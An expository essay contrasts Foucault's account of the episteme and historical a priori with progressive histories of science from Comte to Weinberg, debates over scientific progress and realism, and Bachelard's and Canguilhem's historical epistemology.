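# Foucault's episteme: the history of what makes knowledge possible, and how it differs from a history of scientific progress

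## The question Foucault put to the history of knowledge

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who wrote histories of psychiatry, medicine, prisons and the human sciences. *Episteme*, a Greek word for knowledge, is his term for the foundation shared by everything that counts as knowledge in a given period. He gave the word this sense in *Les Mots et les choses* (1966), the book that made him famous. He argued there that this foundation had changed twice in Europe since the Renaissance, around 1650 and around 1800, and that historians who describe science as a steady approach to truth overlook both changes.

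Foucault states the aim of his book in one long sentence of the preface to *The Order of Things* (1970), its English translation. He wants to bring to light the episteme, the field in which knowledge "grounds its positivity", rather than describe how knowledge progressed towards an objectivity in which today's science could recognise itself. Seen this way, knowledge has a history of "its conditions of possibility" rather than of "its growing perfection". Nearly every phrase in the sentence is a technical term or soon became one.

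### The terms of the sentence

A historian who traces the "growing perfection" of astronomy starts from what astronomers now accept and asks who came closer to it, when, and what held the others back. Foucault proposes to describe knowledge apart from its "rational value", setting aside whether a claim is true without denying that it is true or false. Philosophers call this bracketing. He does not keep to it perfectly. A page later he remarks of the change around 1800, "Not that reason made any progress", which sounds more like denying progress than setting it aside. A charitable reader can take him to mean only that the change in what made knowledge possible was not itself an advance.

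The phrase "conditions of possibility" comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *The Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, second edition 1787), Kant accepted that all knowledge begins with experience but denied that all of it arises out of experience. For instance, everything people perceive appears at some place and time. Kant argued that this is a requirement of perception rather than a fact about how human beings happen to be made, because without space and time there would be no objects of perception at all. A condition of possibility is what must be in place for something to occur or be thought, which is different from a cause. Light bouncing off a cup causes somebody to see it, while space is a condition of seeing it, because nobody could see a cup that was nowhere.

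Kant's conditions of knowledge hold for every human being at all times. Foucault kept the form of Kant's question but gave up this universality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003) describes this as an inversion: Kant looked for what is necessary in the apparently contingent, and Foucault for what might be contingent in the apparently necessary. Foucault's conditions therefore begin and end at particular points in history.

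In Foucault's usage, a body of statements has *positivity* when it exists and is coherent as knowledge in its own time, whether or not it is true. For example, writers on money and trade in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had concepts of value, price and circulation. In the chapter on wealth in *The Order of Things*, Foucault insists that nobody can analyse these concepts without reference to the system from which they "draw their positivity". Later economists' questions about production or labour are useless for this analysis, even where the old words have survived.

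Foucault distinguished between two French words, *connaissance* and *savoir*, that English translates as "knowledge". The translator of *The Archaeology of Knowledge and the Discourse on Language* (1972), the English version of Foucault's 1969 book on method, defines both in his own gloss. *Connaissance* is the relation of a knower to an object, together with the formal rules that govern it; a discipline such as biology is a connaissance. *Savoir* refers to the conditions that a period needs before a type of object can be presented to connaissance and before anyone can formulate a given statement about it. For example, the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus described the parts of plants by their number, form, position and proportion, and dismissed anything in the plant that could not be seen or touched. The accuracy of his description of a particular flower is a matter of connaissance, while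 savoir covers the conditions that allowed a plant to appear to him as something to describe by those four variables. A history of growing perfection is therefore a history of connaissance, which can improve from one year to the next, whereas a history of what makes knowledge possible concerns savoir.

The *episteme* is the field of order on which a period's knowledge rests. In 1966 Foucault wrote that in a given culture at a given moment "there is always only one episteme", and that it underlies practices as much as theories. A currency reform, for example, rests on the same episteme as a treatise on money. In 1969 he redefined the episteme as a set of relations between sciences.

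Foucault also calls a condition tied to a particular period a *historical a priori*. Philosophers traditionally use *a priori* for what does not depend on experience. The historical kind consists of the conditions that let rival claims belong to one field of knowledge during a period, and that can later give way to others. Eighteenth-century naturalists disagreed about whether genera exist in nature, whether species are stable, and how characters pass from one generation to the next. On Foucault's account, all sides took for granted that every creature has a place in a table of visible likenesses and differences. That shared field "rendered equally possible all the differences of opinion".

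Many commentators treat episteme and historical a priori as synonyms. Peters (2021), in *The Episteme and the Historical A Priori*, argues against them by substituting one term for the other. Foucault writes of the historical a priori of a science of living beings, but in his vocabulary it would make no sense to write of the episteme of such a science. The historical a priori belongs to a field and the episteme to a period, and a historian arrives at an episteme by comparing the a prioris of several fields. Peters overstates the case a little by adding that Foucault never speaks of the historical a priori of a whole period. Near the end of the preface, Foucault asks which historical a priori allowed the thought of the Classical age, his name for the years from about 1650 to about 1800, to lay out its "great checkerboard of distinct identities", and he has words, classifications and exchange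 in mind together. But the distinction is worth keeping, because it takes a good deal more evidence to show that the botanists of 1750 shared something with the grammarians than to show that they shared a field with each other.

### Borges's encyclopaedia and the ground of comparison

Foucault says the book began with a passage that made him laugh. It comes from *The Analytical Language of John Wilkins*, a short essay by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges about a seventeenth-century Englishman who designed a universal language. Wilkins divided the universe into forty classes, and each word of his language spelled out its object's place in the scheme. Some of the divisions are odd, and they remind Borges of a Chinese encyclopaedia that he made up. It sorts animals into those the emperor owns, embalmed ones, sucking pigs, stray dogs, animals drawn with a very fine camelhair brush, animals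 that have just broken the water pitcher, and animals that look like flies from far off. Another category is animals "included in the present classification".

Borges draws a sceptical moral: every classification of the universe is arbitrary and conjectural, because nobody knows what the universe is.

Each heading in Borges's list is easy to understand on its own, and even the fabulous beasts are harmless because they have a heading to themselves. Foucault finds it impossible to think the series a, b, c, d, which sets these groups next to one another as if they divided up a single thing. He contrasts it with a character who recites a long string of worms and snakes that will be safe from his saliva until tomorrow. Those creatures are a jumble, but they have a place to be together in the man's mouth. The umbrella and sewing machine in the image the Surrealists loved also share a place, an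 operating table. Borges's animals have no such place. The heading for animals included in the classification makes this worse, because it would have to contain all the other headings while also being one item in the series. Foucault calls what is missing a "table", meaning both the piece of furniture and the chart.

The same question arises for classifications that nobody laughs at. In Foucault's example, anyone would say that two greyhounds are more alike than a cat and a dog, even if the cat and the dog are both tame or broke the water pitcher together. Looking harder at the animals will not explain why tameness counts for so little, since the cat and the dog are both tame. A classifier needs to know which features to compare, how those features can vary, and how much variation amounts to a difference. Foucault calls this a "system of elements" and holds that even the simplest order requires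 one.

Here Foucault departs from Borges. If classifications were merely arbitrary, a historian would have nothing to look for behind them. Foucault maintains that order is an inner law given in things, and also that it exists only in the grid that a glance, an examination or a language lays over them. These claims are in tension, and he does not reconcile them in the preface. But he expects the grid of a period to be regular enough to describe.

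The encyclopaedia has no value as historical evidence, because Borges invented it and Foucault himself treats its China as a country of the Western imagination. It works as a thought experiment by removing a requirement that ordinary classifications meet without anyone noticing. Archival research is needed to establish whether Europeans met that requirement differently in 1700 and 1850.

### Between everyday codes and theories

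Foucault locates this ground, which he calls a "middle region", between two things that historians already study. The first is a culture's codes: its language, habits of perception, exchanges, techniques and values. These give each person, from the start, an order in which to be at home. The second is the scientific theories and philosophical interpretations that explain why there is order at all and why it is this one. People reach the middle region when they step back from their codes far enough to suspect that these may not be the only possible ones, or the best. They then face the bare fact that things can be ordered. On that basis they can criticise the codes and construct their theories.

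Money is a rough example. A shopper who pays the asking price follows a code, and an author who explains why prices have risen has a theory. Both rely on an understanding that all kinds of goods can be measured on one scale and that money can represent them, though neither has to state it. Foucault thinks such understandings differ from age to age. Order may appear continuous and graduated, or piecemeal, and it may be linked to space or to time.

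Foucault calls the middle region "the most fundamental of all", prior to words, perceptions and gestures, and more solid than the theories that try to give it explicit form. He also calls it an experience of order, without explaining whose experience it is. Peters finds a similar wavering in Foucault's account of the historical a priori, and traces this wavering to Edmund Husserl, from whom Foucault took the phrase. Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear to consciousness, and his historical a priori was an invariant that ties every stage of a scientific tradition together. Foucault instead allowed the historical a priori to break down and start anew. In 1966, though, he still sometimes described it in terms of perception and experience, language that Peters considers alien to the 1969 book.

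### A positive unconscious

In a foreword to the 1970 English edition, Foucault tried another way of explaining where he had been working. Historians of science usually follow what scientists knew they were doing: their discoveries, problems and controversies, and the internal economy of their theories. They also try to recover what escaped the scientists, such as influences, implicit philosophies and unseen obstacles. Historians treat this unconscious of science as something negative, "that which resists it, deflects it, or disturbs it", and use it to explain why somebody went astray.

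Foucault wanted to add "a positive unconscious of knowledge", meaning rules that scientists are unaware of too, but that are part of their science and help to constitute it. Naturalists, economists and grammarians of the Classical age, "unknown to themselves", used the same rules to define their objects, form their concepts and build their theories. Occasionally one of them noticed a connection between fields, as when the botanist Michel Adanson wished for an artificial system of plant names, or the economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot compared coinage with language. Foucault considers such glimpses superficial and almost fanciful. He calls the description of the underlying rules *archaeology*, and in this book he does not try to explain what causes them to change.

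Foucault asks a fairly precise question about a writer such as Linnaeus on botany, William Petty on wealth, or Antoine Arnauld on grammar: what did he have to do for contemporaries to accept and use his writing as science? Foucault is not asking what made the writing coherent and true in general, and a botanist could meet these conditions and still be wrong.

Foucault's evidence is an obvious difficulty, because by his own account nobody ever formulated these rules, and he has to infer them from similarities between texts on quite different subjects. The film director Jean-Luc Godard, whom Peters quotes, did not much like Foucault for this reason. Foucault says that people thought one thing at a given time and something else from a certain date, and Godard asked whether anyone can be so sure. Foucault can support such claims only by comparing fields of knowledge, so his case depends heavily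 on which fields he compared and why.

### Why living beings, language and wealth

Foucault's training helped shape this question. He entered the École Normale Supérieure, the elite Paris college for future philosophers, in 1946, when existential phenomenology dominated French philosophy and Jean-Paul Sartre was its leading figure. He came to reject its starting point, the individual consciousness as the source of meaning, and phenomenology is the only approach he rules out in the 1970 foreword. Georges Canguilhem, a historian of biology and medicine, offered him a different model. Canguilhem had developed Gaston Bachelard's work on discontinuities in the sciences, and he sponsored the thesis on madness that Foucault published in 1961. Revel (2013), in *En relisant Les Mots & les Choses*, adds Nietzsche, experimental fiction and the French historians of the day to the sources of Foucault's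 discontinuous history. The 1966 book had sold more than 20,000 copies by that December, a remarkable number for so difficult a text. It also led to a quarrel with Marxists about history and earned him the label "structuralist", which he forcefully rejected in the foreword.

Foucault observed that French historians of science gave priority to mathematics, cosmology and physics, "noble sciences" whose history showed truth emerging almost without interruption. They did not expect such an orderly history from the study of living beings, languages or economic facts, which seemed too exposed to chance, imagery and old tradition. Foucault suspected that this disorder was only apparent, and that errors and naive beliefs might have obeyed the same code as genuine discoveries at a given moment.

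Foucault's choice of fields was shrewd for his purposes. Two astronomers may well agree because they are observing the same planets. But no fact about plants would explain why botanists should follow the same rules as writers on coinage, so if Foucault could show that they did, he would have found a regularity that the accumulation of truths does not explain. For the same reason, he compared the classification of plants with general grammar and the theory of money instead of tracing each field forward to its modern successor, and he left aside what was then known about animal physiology. This changed the usual ranking of great names, and he gave Linnaeus more space than his rival Buffon.

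The choice also limited the book's scope. By 1970 Foucault was calling it a strictly "regional" study, which is much narrower than an account of one episteme for all of a culture's knowledge. He had already conceded in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* that, without "methodological signposting", his analyses might have seemed to describe a culture as a whole. The comparison left out mathematics and physics, the sciences that best support a history of growing perfection.

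## The history of science as progress toward objective truth

Progressive history, which judges past science by what scientists now accept, has its strongest examples in physics and astronomy. Modern astronomers predict planets' positions far more accurately than Ptolemy could in the second century, and none of them wants to return to his system. A history of astronomy that omitted this improvement would be incomplete. Defenders of progressive history also have better arguments than Foucault's phrase "growing perfection" might suggest.

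### From Comte to Weinberg

The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) supplied a general theory for this kind of history. *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte*, Harriet Martineau's translation of a work he published between 1830 and 1842, argues that every branch of knowledge passes through three stages. In the theological stage, people explain events by the acts of gods. In the metaphysical stage, they replace the gods with abstract forces. In the positive stage, they give up the search for ultimate causes and look for laws, meaning constant relations among events. Comte's model was Newton's law of gravitation, which connects the weight of a stone with the motions of the planets. Astronomers can use it without knowing what attraction is.

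According to Comte, the simplest and most general sciences reach the positive stage first, so astronomy came before physics, chemistry and physiology. The study of society would come last, and Comte meant to bring it there himself. After that, the system "can never again change its character", although new knowledge will always be added to it. Comte's history has sharp breaks, as Foucault's does, but they all lead in the same direction and eventually end.

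Comte thought science could not have begun without the early stages. People need facts to form a theory, but they also need a theory to know which facts to look for. He thought only theology could have given them a starting point, because it offered theories before there was any evidence. Astrologers and alchemists kept observing and experimenting because they hoped for power over the world, and Comte credited them with the long series of observations from which positive science grew.

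George Sarton, the Belgian-born Harvard professor who founded the journal *Isis*, turned this outlook into an academic discipline. In 1927, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he called the acquisition of positive knowledge "the only human activity which is truly cumulative and progressive". In *The Life of Science*, Sarton (1948) named Comte as the founder of the history of science. Rather like Foucault, he also argued that historians should divide their subject by period and study all the sciences of a period together, because nobody can separate one science from the rest. But Sarton expected this comparison to reveal continuity, because when one science declined, the historian would see another continue the progress.

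The physicist Steven Weinberg defended writing the history of science as progress, against the professional historians of his day, in his book *To Explain the World* (2015) and in *Eye on the Present*, an essay in The New York Review of Books that December. "In scientific history we really can say who was right", he wrote. His examples were Copernicus against the followers of Ptolemy, and Newton against those of Descartes.

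Weinberg's main subject is how people learned to learn about the world, including which questions they can hope to answer and how they can tell when an answer is correct. He isn't interested in crediting people just for getting facts right. Democritus correctly said around 400 BC that matter consists of atoms, but he had no observations to support this and no way of getting any. Weinberg thinks Ptolemy's insight that a theory must agree numerically with observation mattered more, even though Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move.

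### What would count as progress

Hardly anyone doubts that physicists understand atoms better than they did two centuries ago, but it is hard to say how their theories have improved. In *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén traces theories of the atom from John Dalton, who thought it indivisible, to J. J. Thomson, who found electrons in it, and Ernest Rutherford, who found a nucleus. Niels Bohr then revised Rutherford's model, and Erwin Schrödinger proposed a fully quantum-mechanical theory in 1926. Every theory before Schrödinger's is strictly speaking false, and his may be false too, so progress cannot simply consist of replacing false theories with true ones.

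The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when knowledge accumulates. Knowledge requires a true belief supported by good evidence. On this account, Rutherford could add to knowledge by establishing that most of an atom's mass sits in a small core, even if other parts of his model were wrong. A lucky guess does not add to knowledge, which fits Weinberg's view of Democritus.

Karl Popper and, in more detail, Ilkka Niiniluoto defined scientific progress as increasing closeness to the truth, or truthlikeness. Niiniluoto compares the possibilities that a theory T allows with a complete true description of the world, C\*, to give a number between 0 and 1, written Tr(T, C\*). Science progresses when scientists replace T with a theory T′ that is closer to the truth, so that Tr(T, C\*) < Tr(T′, C\*). One false theory can therefore be better than another, which seems necessary if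 the history of atomic theory is to count as progress.

However, the ranking can depend on the language used. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" has one error, and a forecast of "cold, dry, still" has three. The philosopher David Miller invented two new words. "Minnesotan" weather is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" weather is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast is now wrong on all three counts, while the second is wrong only about the temperature. It is difficult to say in general which language is the right one for measuring truth, even though most people will feel that "rainy" is a proper term and "Minnesotan" is a trick. This matters for history too, since Foucault claims that people in different periods sorted things by different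 features.

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan avoided the difficulty by defining progress as growth in the power to solve problems. Laudan judges a theory by the number and importance of the problems it solves and leaves unsolved, according to the standards of the tradition in which scientists are working. For example, Bohr's theory explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which Rutherford's could not. Bird objects that a problem may be imaginary. The medieval scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory of why it does so would hardly have been progress. Laudan accepts that his definition could count such a theory as progress. He thinks scientists can check whether they have solved a problem, but not whether a theory has come closer to the truth.

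Dellsén also describes a more recent proposal that defines progress as an increase in understanding, meaning the ability to explain and predict correctly. But the choice between truth and problem-solving matters more for historians. Someone who adopts Laudan's definition can write a history of progress without claiming that present science is true. Weinberg needs a stronger argument because he writes of "progress toward truth".

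### What Einstein kept of Newton

Physicists have replaced Newton's mechanics but still use it every day, because it is very nearly correct at speeds far below that of light. Newton's formula for the momentum of a body is mass times velocity, *mv*. In Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), momentum is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. When *v* is much smaller than *c*, this is very nearly *mv*(1 + *v*²/2*c*²), so Newton's value is too small by a fraction of about *v*²/2*c*².

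The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Newton's figure for its momentum is too low by about half the square of that ratio, or five parts in a billion. This is like an error of five millimetres in a thousand kilometres. At a tenth of the speed of light, his figure would be too low by about half of one per cent, and at nine-tenths it would be less than half the correct value.

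Einstein's theory explains both why Newtonian astronomers succeeded and when their methods fail. Weinberg made this his main example of lasting progress in a reply to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books in February 2016. Relativity, he wrote, "explained why Newton's theory works, when it does work", without making Newton's work a mistake or reviving Descartes's.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued that philosophers and physicists conclude far too much from such examples. An old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory assigns nearly the same value to every quantity in the old one, under suitable conditions. Some textbooks derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's by letting the speed of light go to infinity, which contradicts relativity. Laudan does not dispute the calculation above, in which *c* stays fixed and *v* is small.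 But nineteenth-century physicists also made claims about the density and fine structure of the ether, the medium in which they thought light waves travelled. Relativity has no ether, so it assigns them no values.

Laudan is right about the ether, and his point limits what the momentum calculation can prove. Later physicists kept many of the older measurements and equations, but much less of the older picture of what the world contains. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré drew on this difference in 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Augustin Fresnel had derived equations for how much light a surface reflects by thinking about motions in the ether. The equations reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism with a quite different interpretation. Poincaré concluded that scientists discover real relations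 between things, while the things themselves remain hidden. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989, and it is now called structural realism.

### Why successful predictions need explaining

According to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realists hold that the best scientific theories are at least approximately true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. If electrons did not exist, it would be very odd that people who assume they do can predict so much so accurately. Applied to history, the argument is that predictions have improved because theories have come closer to the truth.

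Laudan answered with a list of a dozen theories that scientists once had good evidence for, but whose central entities do not exist. It includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning bodies gave off. The most damaging case is the ether. Fresnel's ether theory implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, and physicists then observed it. Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity. Atoms do exist, but eighteenth-century atomic theory worked so badly that most chemists abandoned it. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory about real things, there were half a dozen successful ones about things that do not exist.

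The ratio is only a guess, and the list is uneven, since the evidence for humours was always much weaker than the evidence for modern physiology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moti Mizrahi instead collected 124 theories, picked 40 at random, and found that scientists still accepted 72 per cent of those and had abandoned only 15 per cent. This is a fairer way to count, but it does not settle much, because Mizrahi counts a theory as a survivor if scientists accept it now, and Laudan's question is how much that acceptance proves.

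Peter Lewis found a more serious flaw in Laudan's argument. Suppose that every true theory succeeds and that 5 per cent of false theories succeed by luck. If 20 theories in every 1,000 are true, 20 true theories and 49 false ones will succeed, so most successful theories will be false. If 500 in every 1,000 are true, 500 true theories and only 25 false ones will succeed. Success is an equally good test of truth in both cases. Laudan's list may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare. The realist still has to show that they have become common.

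Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos concede that many successful theories were false as wholes, but argue that the parts responsible for the success were roughly true and survived in later theories. Kyle Stanford suspects that this match is guaranteed, because realists use present science to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the success. Psillos replies that historians can find out what made a theory succeed without looking at its successor. His example is Newton's theory, which accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein could credit this to Newton's law of attraction independently of his own theory of gravity, and he then required his theory to yield that law as a limiting case.

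Critics continue to produce difficult cases, such as Dana Tulodziecki's study (2021) of the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease. The realists' defence is reasonable, but it gives the historian an incomplete account. Someone who follows Kitcher and Psillos can trace parts of Fresnel's optics into Maxwell's and beyond, but this leaves out much of what Fresnel believed about light, including the ether he thought he was describing.

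### What hindsight reveals

A historian who knows the right answer can also look for what stopped people from finding it. According to Weinberg, Aristotle had good evidence that the Earth is round, because its shadow on the moon is curved and the stars overhead change as a traveller goes north or south. But he never used the stars to estimate the Earth's size. He saw no need for experiments, presumably because he thought artificial situations could teach little about nature. He also believed that understanding a thing meant knowing its purpose. Weinberg can identify these as obstacles because he knows how later scientists got past them.

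The historian David Lindberg thought it unfair and pointless to measure Aristotle by modern science, "as though his goal was to answer our questions". Weinberg calls this nonsense, because scientists are trying to understand the world and not merely to satisfy their contemporaries' curiosity. For Weinberg, some questions, such as what the natural place of fire is, lead nowhere, while others are good but premature. Nobody could make progress on "What is the world made of?" until chemists could measure weights accurately, at the end of the eighteenth century. This is close to Foucault's idea that a period has its own conditions for knowledge, except that Weinberg needs the modern answer to identify the condition.

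Hindsight can also make an explanation too easy. Sarton asks why nobody before William Harvey, who published in 1628, discovered that blood circulates. The Greek physician Galen had taught that blood seeps from the right side of the heart to the left through invisible pores. The pores don't exist, but even Leonardo da Vinci, who dissected many hearts, failed to reject them. Sarton blames "nothing but prejudice". Yet he also explains that Galen needed the pores because he believed the liver made the blood and some of it had to reach the left side. In another essay in the same book, Sarton gives a much better explanation that relies less on prejudice, saying that nobody can explain Harvey's discovery without the development of anatomy, chemistry and mechanics.

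The history of biological classification from Linnaeus to Darwin fits well with an account of science as progress. In 1735 Linnaeus sorted plants by counting their stamens and pistils. His scheme let botanists identify specimens quickly, but he knew that it was artificial and sometimes grouped very different plants together. He wanted a natural system, but could not say what would make one natural because he believed that God had created the species separately. Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu came closer in 1789 by using many characters at once to group plants into families. In 1796 Georges Cuvier argued from fossil bones that some species had died out, and in 1809 Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that species change, though he was wrong about how. In 1859 Charles Darwin provided the basis for a natural system by explaining that species resemble one another because they share ancestors. He also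 explained much of how they came to differ through natural selection.

Darwin saw the history this way. He wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that common descent was the hidden bond naturalists had been looking for without knowing it. This view explains why so many of Jussieu's families have lasted, which no botanist of 1789 could have done. Plants that share many characters usually share ancestors as well. The view also assumes that Linnaeus and Darwin were working on the same problem, whereas Foucault puts a break between them.

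### The charge of Whig history

Critics of such stories call them "Whig history", a phrase from the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield. The Whigs were an English political party whose historians described the past as the triumph of parliamentary liberty over its enemies. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Butterfield condemned the study of the past "with one eye, so to speak, upon the present". According to Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, Butterfield argued that every general history has to leave things out, and that a Whig historian leaves out whatever does not lead to the present. This hides how change happens, because it usually comes from struggles between opponents and not from the victory of the progressive side.

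The story of Linnaeus and Darwin has this fault. It includes Cuvier for his work on extinction but omits his firm opposition to the idea that species change. Cuvier helped make Darwin's theory possible while arguing against theories of that kind, and a history written as a series of contributions leading to Darwin cannot show both roles.

But Butterfield never doubted that science progresses. In 1949 he wrote that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity". Historians of science took up his word in the 1960s and 1970s, while trying to separate their discipline from the teaching and promotion of science, and they changed its meaning. They objected above all to describing people with modern concepts those people did not have, as in writing about Aristotle's "biology". Jardine does not find this complaint in the 1931 book, and he thinks historians cannot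 interpret or explain the past without some anachronism of this kind. Still, the later complaint is closer to Foucault than Butterfield's is.

Weinberg agrees with the critics that historians should not divide past scientists into heroes and fools, or imagine that earlier people thought as we do but with less information. Galileo was wrong about comets in his dispute with the Jesuit Orazio Grassi, and Newton fudged some of his calculations. But Weinberg still keeps present knowledge as a standard, and he finds support in Butterfield, who had allowed that if morality were absolute and the same for all times, historians would have to tell the story of its gradual discovery. Butterfield did not believe in such a morality, but he did believe in universal and unchanging laws of nature. Weinberg argues that, by Butterfield's own reasoning, historians of physics may therefore tell the story of how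 people discovered those laws.

This is a good answer as long as present science is right. Arthur Silverstein, the Johns Hopkins professor to whom Weinberg replied in The New York Review of Books, doubted that historians can count on that. Around 1900 Paul Ehrlich proposed that cells form antibodies spontaneously and carry them on their surface, and that contact with the matching germ or toxin makes the cells produce more. Immunologists dropped the theory when they found that the body can make antibodies even against newly invented chemicals, because it seemed impossible for evolution to have provided for so many. From the 1920s to the 1960s a progressive historian would have had to write that Ehrlich was wrong. Immunologists now accept a later theory by Macfarlane Burnet, which Silverstein considers substantially the same as Ehrlich's.

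Weinberg replied that some judgements will not change. He knew of no generally accepted theory in the exact sciences since phlogiston and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, that had turned out to be "simply wrong". The ether is an obvious difficulty for this claim, unless a theory whose equations survive does not count as simply wrong. The claim also applies only to the exact sciences, so it does not cover Ehrlich's immunology, or the natural history, grammar and analysis of wealth from which Foucault took his evidence.

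## Progress through breaks: Bachelard, Cavaillès and Canguilhem

Weinberg wants a historian's verdicts to last, so a case like Ehrlich's is awkward for him. The French philosophers Gaston Bachelard, Jean Cavaillès and Georges Canguilhem, writing decades earlier, expected such verdicts to change. They had no doubt that science progresses, but they thought scientists make progress by overturning their own concepts. Bachelard concluded that historians must then revise their histories too.

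This approach is now called "historical epistemology". *Épistémologie* is the usual French word for the philosophy of science. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Epistemology and History* (2012), Canguilhem used the phrase "historical epistemology" in an essay on Bachelard, *The History of Science in the Epistemological Works of Gaston Bachelard* (1963), and Dominique Lecourt made it the title of a book in 1969.

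### Sponges and other obstacles

Bachelard (1884–1962) taught physics and chemistry in a secondary school before he became a philosopher. In *La formation de l'esprit scientifique* (1938), he asks why sciences stagnate. He blames the answers people already have, rather than the complexity of nature or the weakness of the senses. When an answer satisfies people enough that they stop asking, Bachelard calls it an *epistemological obstacle*. For example, a pupil who pushes a block of wood under water feels it push back, and attributes the resistance to the wood rather than the water. Until the pupil gives up this idea, it is hard to see why a floating block and a sunken stone obey the same law.

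One chapter of the book is about sponges. In 1731 the French naturalist René-Antoine de Réaumur wanted to explain why air is easy to compress, but not when it is contained in water. Edme Mariotte had suggested that air dissolves in water as salt does. Réaumur found this difficult to conceive and compared air to a sponge instead. A sponge wrapped in a waterproof skin and sunk in water shrinks when a piston presses on the water. Without the skin, water fills the holes and the sponge hardly yields. Réaumur supposed that water gets into the grains of air in the same way. He admitted that these grains might look nothing like a sponge, but he still explained their behaviour by their sponginess. As Bachelard points out, everyone knows what a sponge does, so the explanation did not feel like a theory.

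Benjamin Franklin called ordinary matter a kind of sponge for the electric fluid, and Anton Brugmans thought iron was a sponge for the magnetic fluid. The Dutch physicist Jan Hendrik van Swinden rejected Brugmans's idea in 1785, but only after many experiments. He complained that people admitted the sponge was a misleading metaphor but kept using it to explain things.

Bachelard does not object to analogies that come after a theory. A modern teacher may compare an electric generator to a pump to illustrate voltage and current, which physicists have already defined. When Jean-Paul Marat, the future revolutionary, compared an electrical machine to a pump in 1782, he had only the comparison. Bachelard asks what anyone could have done with it, and whether they should have made the wheel go back and forth like a piston.

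An *epistemological break* occurs when scientists stop refining a familiar idea and replace it with one that has no counterpart in everyday experience. In 1804 Giovanni Aldini described sending electric discharges through milk, urine, wine and beer to find out how the properties of the electric fluid varied with the substance it crossed. Georg Ohm's concept of resistance, from 1826, made this inquiry pointless. Resistance is voltage divided by current, *R* = *V*/*I*. If 6 volts drive a current of 0.002 amperes through a tube of beer, the beer's resistance is 3,000 ohms, and any wire or tube of milk that gives the same readings has the same resistance. The liquid affects the current only through its resistance, a quantity Aldini would not have arrived at by testing more liquids.

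Canguilhem quotes Bachelard's verdict that "there remains nothing, absolutely nothing" in present science of the eighteenth-century picture of electricity as a substance with sensible qualities. The verdict is right about Franklin's image of the sponge, but it would be unfair to his work as a whole, because physicists still accept his principle that electric charge is neither created nor destroyed.

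Bachelard dated the most recent break to 1905, the year of special relativity, and wrote that the theory's "historical antecedents explain nothing". Weinberg used the same theory as his main example of lasting progress. They can both be right, because Weinberg means the calculations and Bachelard means the concepts. Relativity kept Newton's results for slow bodies but dropped his absolute time, which was supposed to pass at the same rate for everybody.

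### Lapsed and sanctioned history

Bachelard gave the historian and the philosopher of science different jobs. A historian records that Réaumur explained air by comparing it to sponges, which remains a fact however bad the explanation was. The philosopher has to judge the explanation, working backwards from present science. Only part of what people once accepted as science survives this test. In 1951 Bachelard called that part *sanctioned history* and the rest *lapsed history*.

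Phlogiston belongs to lapsed history. Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, does not exist either, but Bachelard credits the theory of caloric with inspiring the Scottish chemist Joseph Black to measure how much heat different substances need for the same rise in temperature. A gram of water needs about nine times as much as a gram of iron. Physicists still use this quantity, called specific heat, so Black's work belongs to sanctioned history. Weinberg grouped phlogiston and caloric as theories that were simply wrong. Bachelard separates what lasted in the study of heat from what did not, much as Kitcher and Psillos do, but he is not trying to show that the old theory was approximately true.

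A history written in this way is *recurrent*, meaning that historians judge past science by present science and must rewrite the history whenever present science changes. For example, Newton thought that light consists of particles. To explain the coloured rings that appear where a curved lens touches flat glass, he added that the particles pass through regular "fits" in which they are easily reflected or easily transmitted. After Fresnel's success with waves, a historian writing in 1850 would probably have treated the particles as a mistake and the fits as an attempt to rescue it. But in 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, and in the 1920s Louis de Broglie associated waves with particles of matter. Bachelard could then describe Newton's optics as a particle theory in its simple parts and "pre-wave-like" in its more elaborate ones. The fits now looked more interesting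 because physicists had changed their minds about light, not necessarily because the historian of 1850 had misread Newton.

Bachelard (1951), in *L'actualité de l'histoire des sciences*, argued that a history of science has no content unless it recounts growth, so its historians have to make value judgements. He took the standard for these judgements from present-day science. The history therefore needs revising whenever scientists reform their science, or it would measure growth by a standard they had given up. He added that historians who claim not to judge still do so, for instance when they tell of a genius whom contemporaries rejected and posterity proved right.

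Canguilhem defends this view against the charge of relativism. Goethe had said that people must rewrite history from time to time because progress brings new points of view, not because they discover new facts. Canguilhem replies that in science new points of view cannot be separated from new facts. He thinks that Goethe, who stubbornly opposed Newton's optics, would have made a bad historian of science. On this argument, a historian writing after de Broglie has both a different perspective from one writing in 1850 and the benefit of what physicists learned about light in between.

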